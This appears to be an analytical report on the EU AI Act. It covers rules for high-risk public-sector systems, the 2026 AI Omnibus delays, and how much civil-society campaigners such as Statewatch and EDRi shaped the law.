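Suppose a city scores welfare claimants and cuts benefits for some who score high, and a border authority scores visa applicants and refuses some of them. The rules work as follows in these cases once they all apply.

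| | City | Border authority |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the provider use the filter? | No, because the system profiles people | No, for the same reason |
| FRIA | Required | Required |
| Database entry | Public, with a summary of the FRIA | Closed, without a summary |
| Notice to the person | Required | Required, unless the use counts as law enforcement |
| Explanation | Yes, unless another law makes an exception | Doubtful for people who apply from abroad |
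| Complaint to the regulator | Open to people and organisations | Open to people and organisations |
| Collective consumer action | Unlikely | Unlikely |

A claimant who loses money can ask the city what part the score played. A local journalist or welfare group can find the system in the database without waiting for a claimant to come forward, read the FRIA summary, and complain if the city seems to have ignored an affected group.

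An organisation that supports migrants is in a much weaker position. It has the same right to complain about the border authority, but it cannot learn from the database that the system exists, so it will probably have to hear of it from applicants who received a notice. The applicants may also have fewer rights, because under Article 2 the Act applies to affected persons "located in the Union", and most people apply for a visa from outside it. EU visa law entitles them to reasons for a refusal and to an appeal, but not necessarily to an account of how an AI system contributed.

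### What the AI Omnibus changed

Negotiators agreed on the AI Omnibus on 7 May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The final text postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The postponement covers three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 27 is in one of them, so deployers do not have to carry out a FRIA until December 2027. The duty to notify people moves to the same date. Articles 49, 85 and 86 are outside these sections, so registration, complaints and explanations were not formally delayed.

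People will probably have to wait for explanations too. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, and the postponed provisions include Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. A claimant could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers directly to Annex III, but a court would have to settle that. Registration also depends on Article 6. People can complain now, but only about breaches of rules already in force, such as the bans. The Omnibus did not postpone collective actions, and Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026.

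If the first unit of a model is on sale or in use before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change to its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline was in the original Act, but the Omnibus made the cutoff for existing systems sixteen months later, so more systems qualify. A city could buy another copy of an unchanged model in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply.

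The Commission had also proposed deleting Article 49(2), so that providers could use the filter without registering. Parliament and the Council kept the registration, but providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for treating a system as not high-risk or list the countries where it is available. Outside policing and migration, they must still state publicly which condition they rely on, for example that the system performs a "narrow procedural task".

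Two smaller changes affect oversight. Deployers may now refer to their data protection assessment in the FRIA, or copy parts of that assessment into it, instead of rewriting the same material. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority. They can still use any powers they have under other laws to ask a company or public body directly.

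### The protest letters and the case for simplification

Civil-society groups opposed the changes in a new series of letters. The first, published in Digitale Gesellschaft's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, came shortly before the Commission's proposal and warned that providers could "secretly exempt themselves". EDRi announced the February letter in *AI Omnibus* (2026) and published the April letter. The November 2026 letter, which the French human rights league (LDH) published in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), concerns a separate omnibus on data protection and the confidentiality of communications.

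| Date | Main demand | Signatories | Statewatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Do not reopen the EU's digital laws | 127 | Not listed |
| February 2026 | Keep Article 49(2) | 60, including public authorities and individuals | Not established |
| 15 April 2026 | Reject the AI Omnibus | 41 | Not listed |
| 19 November 2026 | Do not weaken data protection | A broad coalition, including businesses and individuals | Not established |

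After the May agreement, Amnesty International, EDRi and seven other groups again called on lawmakers to reject the Omnibus. Statewatch was not among those named, but its absence from these texts does not mean it supported the changes. It is a full member of EDRi, which signed at least the first three letters.

The April letter's signatories objected to the procedure as well as the content. They wrote that the Commission had not produced an impact assessment or held an adequate public consultation, although it was changing a law that had barely begun to apply. On the proposed deletion of Article 49(2), EDRi cited the Commission's own estimate that a company would save about €100 by not registering, which makes the deletion hard to justify on grounds of cost.

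Lawmakers had a better argument for the delay, which was that technical standards and many of the national supervisory authorities were late. According to the final text, this made the burden on companies heavier than expected. A provider without a standard has to guess how much testing is enough. The argument is weaker for deployers, because a city does not need a technical standard to record who its system affects.

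Some critics thought the Omnibus did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She called the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that the EU had only gained time.

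## How did the signatories judge the final law in 2024, and how much of it was their doing?

In 2024 the signatories judged the AI Act a limited improvement for most people and a failure for migrants. Their campaign probably helped create some of the new duties, especially the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). They had much less influence on the rules for police and border authorities, which governments settled in closed talks.

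The signatories' verdicts come from two texts. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition published its statement on 13 March 2024, the day Parliament approved the law. The coalition wrote it collectively and listed Statewatch as a member, so it is the closest thing to Statewatch's own verdict. The second text, an EDRi-led analysis that Amnesty International published on 3 April, compares the law with the wider campaign's demands. None of its eleven contributors came from Statewatch. They credited the support of "all the organisations in our coalition", but this does not show that Statewatch approved the text. Much of their passage on migration repeats the March statement.

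### A separate regime for police and border authorities?

#ProtectNotSurveil acknowledged that the Act "takes positive steps in other areas". Its main charge was that lawmakers had created "a parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities, under pressure from governments, police and the security industry.

The charge is accurate on transparency, because the public cannot see these authorities' systems in the EU database. However, the coalition's claim that the authorities were exempt from "the most important rules and safeguards" overstates the exemption for police and border guards. They must still carry out a FRIA and arrange human oversight, and their suppliers must meet the same accuracy and data quality standards as other sellers of high-risk systems.

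Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a company. The coalition called this a blanket exemption for any activity that governments "deem relevant" to national security. The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrower than that, since the Act still covers ordinary police work. But according to Recital 24, as reproduced by DATUREX, a system sold for law enforcement falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security.

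The ban on live facial recognition applies when police use it to keep public order at a demonstration. But if the interior ministry says that the demonstrators threaten national security, it can argue that the Act does not apply at all, and a court would have to decide. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that this exemption, in Article 2(3), contradicts earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, and that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. Other EU laws may still limit what governments can do. The April analysis criticised the lack of clear national procedures for checking whether a threat is real. The AI Omnibus left the exemption unchanged. Some campaigners have since turned to national law. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan recommended stricter safeguards for Slovenia.

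The coalition objected that AI in the EU's large migration databases would not have to comply until 2030. The date is correct, since Article 111 of the Act (Future of Life Institute) gives AI components in service before 2 August 2027 until 31 December 2030 to comply. *Automating Authority*, a Statewatch report on AI in policing and border control (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), explains that the delay matters because the EU plans to profile travellers with algorithms in two of these databases, one for visas and one for travel authorisations. The profiling is meant to find people who supposedly pose a "security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risk".

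The databases' deadline is only five months later than the one for other public authorities' older systems. Those other systems lose their extra time if their design changes significantly, but Article 111 sets no such condition for the databases. The bans in Article 5 already apply to all of them. Statewatch therefore exaggerated in its April 2025 press release, *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, when it described a "total exemption" until at least 2031 for high-risk systems used by EU and national authorities.

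The March statement contains an error about the high-risk list in Annex III. The coalition wrote that the list leaves out biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners and tools for forecasting migration. But Annex III does list remote biometric identification, as Statewatch noted in 2025. In April, the joint analysis referred only to "non-remote" identification. Even that omission is doubtful, because the migration section of Annex III covers systems for detecting, recognising or identifying people, except for checking travel documents. A scanner that searches a database to find out who someone is probably counts as high-risk, while one that only checks a traveller against a passport does not. The coalition was right about forecasts, because Annex III covers risk assessments of individual travellers but not predictions of how many people will arrive at a border.

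The complaint about exports is also correct. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Act covers providers who sell AI systems or put them into service in the EU, and providers outside the EU whose systems produce output for use there. A French company that sells a social-scoring system to a foreign government for use abroad falls into neither group. The April analysis adds that exported high-risk systems do not have to meet the Act's safeguards either.

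### Accessibility, energy and technical standards

The April analysis was more positive about accessibility, one of the nine goals of November 2021. Providers must make high-risk systems accessible to people with disabilities. The signatories had wanted this for every AI system, so the European Disability Forum called the result a "partial win".

The contributors described the rules on energy as a "tentative first step". The 2021 draft had no energy requirements, but providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, now have to document how much energy their models consume. Official standards are also supposed to help reduce the energy and other resources that high-risk systems use. The contributors objected that lawmakers had done little about water and minerals. The Act also falls short of the signatories' original demand for public information, because Article 53 only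 requires providers to give the documentation to regulators who request it.

The signatories wanted the European standards bodies to settle only technical questions, but this demand largely failed. Under Article 40, regulators presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it follows the official standards covering them. Those requirements include data quality and human oversight, so the standards bodies can still influence how much bias a provider may accept. Lawmakers did add a call for balanced representation in standard-setting, and they kept a power from the 2021 draft that lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards neglect fundamental rights.

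Since 2026, the Commission must also ask the standards bodies for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Civil-society groups can try to influence the standards from inside the process, and ECNL (2024), which works on the law affecting NGOs, explained how in a guide to enforcing the Act. It also warned that this takes skills and resources, which makes it a demanding substitute for what the signatories had asked for.

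The contributors ended by urging lawmakers elsewhere to learn from "the EU’s many mistakes". They also announced a guide to help civil society get as much as possible out of the law.

### How lawmakers and industry judged it

Lawmakers presented the same compromises as an achievement. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in its press release on the December 2023 deal that the Act offered strong safeguards "against any abuses of technology by public authorities". Breton (2023), the commissioner responsible, wrote in *The European AI Act is here!* that "we do not want any mass surveillance in Europe" and called the exceptions for facial recognition few and well defined. He also described the law as a "launchpad" for European start-ups.

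Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the law with. The EU had no specific rules on police use of live facial recognition, so Breton saw a ban with exceptions as a new restriction. The April analysis compared the law with a complete ban and said that it "paves the way to legalise" some uses for the first time. That is a fair political prediction, because governments now have an agreed list of acceptable purposes, but it is less exact legally, since police still need a national law before they can use the exceptions.

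Parliament announced stricter limits on police use of facial recognition in recordings than the adopted law contains. It said police could use the technology only to search for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, but Article 26(10) refers simply to "a criminal offence". The contributors noticed this in April and warned that the threshold was lower than under existing data protection law.

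CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, had different complaints. When governments' diplomats approved the final wording in early 2024, the group said that many of the rules were unclear and could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. CCIA was worried about the burden on companies, while the coalition was worried mainly about exceptions for public authorities. Lawmakers could have removed those exceptions without adding to most companies' paperwork, so the fact that both sides were unhappy doesn't show that the law struck the right balance.

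### Evidence that the campaign worked

The earliest evidence of the signatories' influence concerns the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Statewatch and 60 other organisations had asked for "red lines" that January, and the proposal contained four bans, while the Commission's earlier white paper had proposed none. According to EDRi's *From ‘trustworthy AI’ to curtailing harmful uses*, several Commission staff said that Article 5, which contains the bans, would not have existed without civil-society campaigning. A member of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager's staff said of the NGOs' influence, "I would not have imagined this a year ago".

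EDRi did not name these officials, and it had an interest in showing results. Still, statements by people who worked on the proposal are better evidence than the similar wording EDRi also cited, such as "mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces", which other groups could also have used. The letter was also only one part of the pressure, since EDRi's allies were running a petition against biometric surveillance and 116 members of Parliament wrote in support of the red lines.

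Parliament's draft report of April 2022 shows more clearly which demands lawmakers accepted and when. Access Now, a digital-rights group that helped write the November 2021 statement, compared the report with that statement in *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*.

| Demand | Commission draft, 2021 | Parliament's draft report, April 2022 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime by person | No | Yes | In part |
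| Ban on predicting crime by place | No | No | No |
| Ban on emotion recognition | No | No | In part |
| FRIA by deployers | No | No | In part |
| Registration by public authorities that use high-risk systems | No | Yes | Yes, but not publicly for police and migration |
| Right to complain | No | Yes | Yes |

The ban on predicting whether a person will commit a crime appeared in the draft seven weeks after Fair Trials, EDRi, Statewatch and others published their statement on the subject. They may have persuaded Parliament's negotiators, but the timing doesn't prove it, because many of them had been making the same case in private and in earlier papers.

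The evidence of the signatories' influence is better for the FRIA. They had already asked for it when the Commission and, at first, Parliament's negotiators left it out, so someone had to change the negotiators' minds. The April analysis says its contributors "successfully convinced EU institutions", and claims the same success for deployers' duty to register. ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) also credits two years of advocacy by the coalition. Parliament's press release credits its members instead, but both accounts can be true if campaigners persuaded members of Parliament, who then persuaded the governments.

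Statewatch itself can take little credit for this. ECNL says it made detailed proposals on how to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Statewatch signed on to the demand, but its own research and drafting were mostly about migration, where the campaign achieved least.

### Other influences on the law

ECNL noted that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises the EU institutions on new laws, had also warned about facial recognition in public places. Lawmakers who wanted to restrict it could cite official bodies as well as campaigners, so nobody can say how much the joint statements added on this point.

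Police forces lobbied in the other direction. Jones and Lanneau obtained an internal EU document on the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers. According to the document, the group's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and on whether police must publish the AI systems they use. This too is a lobby's account of its own success, but the final law matches it closely, since police systems are registered in the closed section of the database. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, also based on internal documents, describes how governments pushed for exceptions for police and border authorities.

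The last trilogue favoured the governments. ECNL reported that the talks lasted over 36 hours, the first 22 without a break. After a night without sleep, Spain, which chaired the Council, pressed Parliament to accept compromises on policing and national security that negotiators had not discussed in the preparatory meetings. By then, civil-society groups could do little more than send letters, such as the one EDRi published that week.

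Companies also had far more access than NGOs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found that corporate interests accounted for 66 per cent of the meetings about the Act with members of Parliament in 2023, and 86 per cent of those with senior Commission officials. These figures don't measure how much the meetings influenced the law, and the largest technology companies were mainly concerned with the rules for advanced AI models.

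Academic research does not settle how much the signatories influenced the law. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) studied what companies, NGOs and other groups wanted from the Act, not what they got. Lake (2026), in a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared the views organisations submitted to the Commission in 2020 with the law adopted in 2024. He found that their disagreements followed shared sets of beliefs that cut across industry and civil society. Even if the law matches some of these beliefs, that can't show who influenced it, especially if companies and NGOs asked for the same thing.

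### Statewatch's work on police and border AI since 2024

After the Act was adopted, Statewatch went back to collecting documents. For *Automating Authority*, published in April 2025, Jones and Lanneau obtained hundreds of pages from EU institutions, agencies and working groups. They found, among other things, that:

- Europol, the EU's police agency, was building a test environment, part of which would let staff try out algorithms on "a live, operational dataset containing personal data";
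- the EU's asylum agency was developing a tool to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from the way they speak;
- the agency that runs the migration databases had considered a "centre of excellence" for AI, designed by the consultancy Deloitte, but had apparently dropped the plan.

Jones and Lanneau wrote that they had found "no smoking guns". Studies for the EU institutions had also suggested using AI to assign asylum seekers to detention centres, but Jones and Lanneau knew of no authority that was doing so.

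Jones and Lanneau also identified a gap that neither of the 2024 texts mentions. The Act does not apply to foreign authorities or international organisations that use AI while cooperating with EU police, as long as these bodies provide "adequate safeguards" for people's rights. The Act does not define these safeguards. European police could therefore send data to Interpol, which is building an AI platform for analysing it, and use results from a system that does not have to comply with the Act. Jones and Lanneau did not show that this had happened.

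In June 2025 Statewatch published another report, announced in *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025). It found that police across Europe were using data and algorithms to predict where crimes might occur and to profile people, despite what Statewatch called the EU's "apparent ban". Predicting where crimes might occur does not break that ban, because lawmakers never included it. #ProtectNotSurveil has built *Digital Borders Exposed*, an online tool that shows which surveillance technologies authorities use at Europe's borders, where, and under which EU laws. The tool gives the public some of the information hidden in the closed section of the EU database.

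Statewatch's most recent work is about Europol. On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace the agency's current rules. The European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* describes the proposal as giving Europol clearer responsibilities and more flexibility. In *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), Lanneau warned that Europol could collect data about people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether it was relevant. Europol can currently store data only on set categories of people, such as suspects and victims, and only for existing investigations.

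The new proposal would also let Europol, the EU's police agency, take part in projects under the EU's main research programme and receive research money itself. At present, Europol may only advise the programme. In 2022, Statewatch had found that the EU was spending such money on border AI while still drafting the rules for it.
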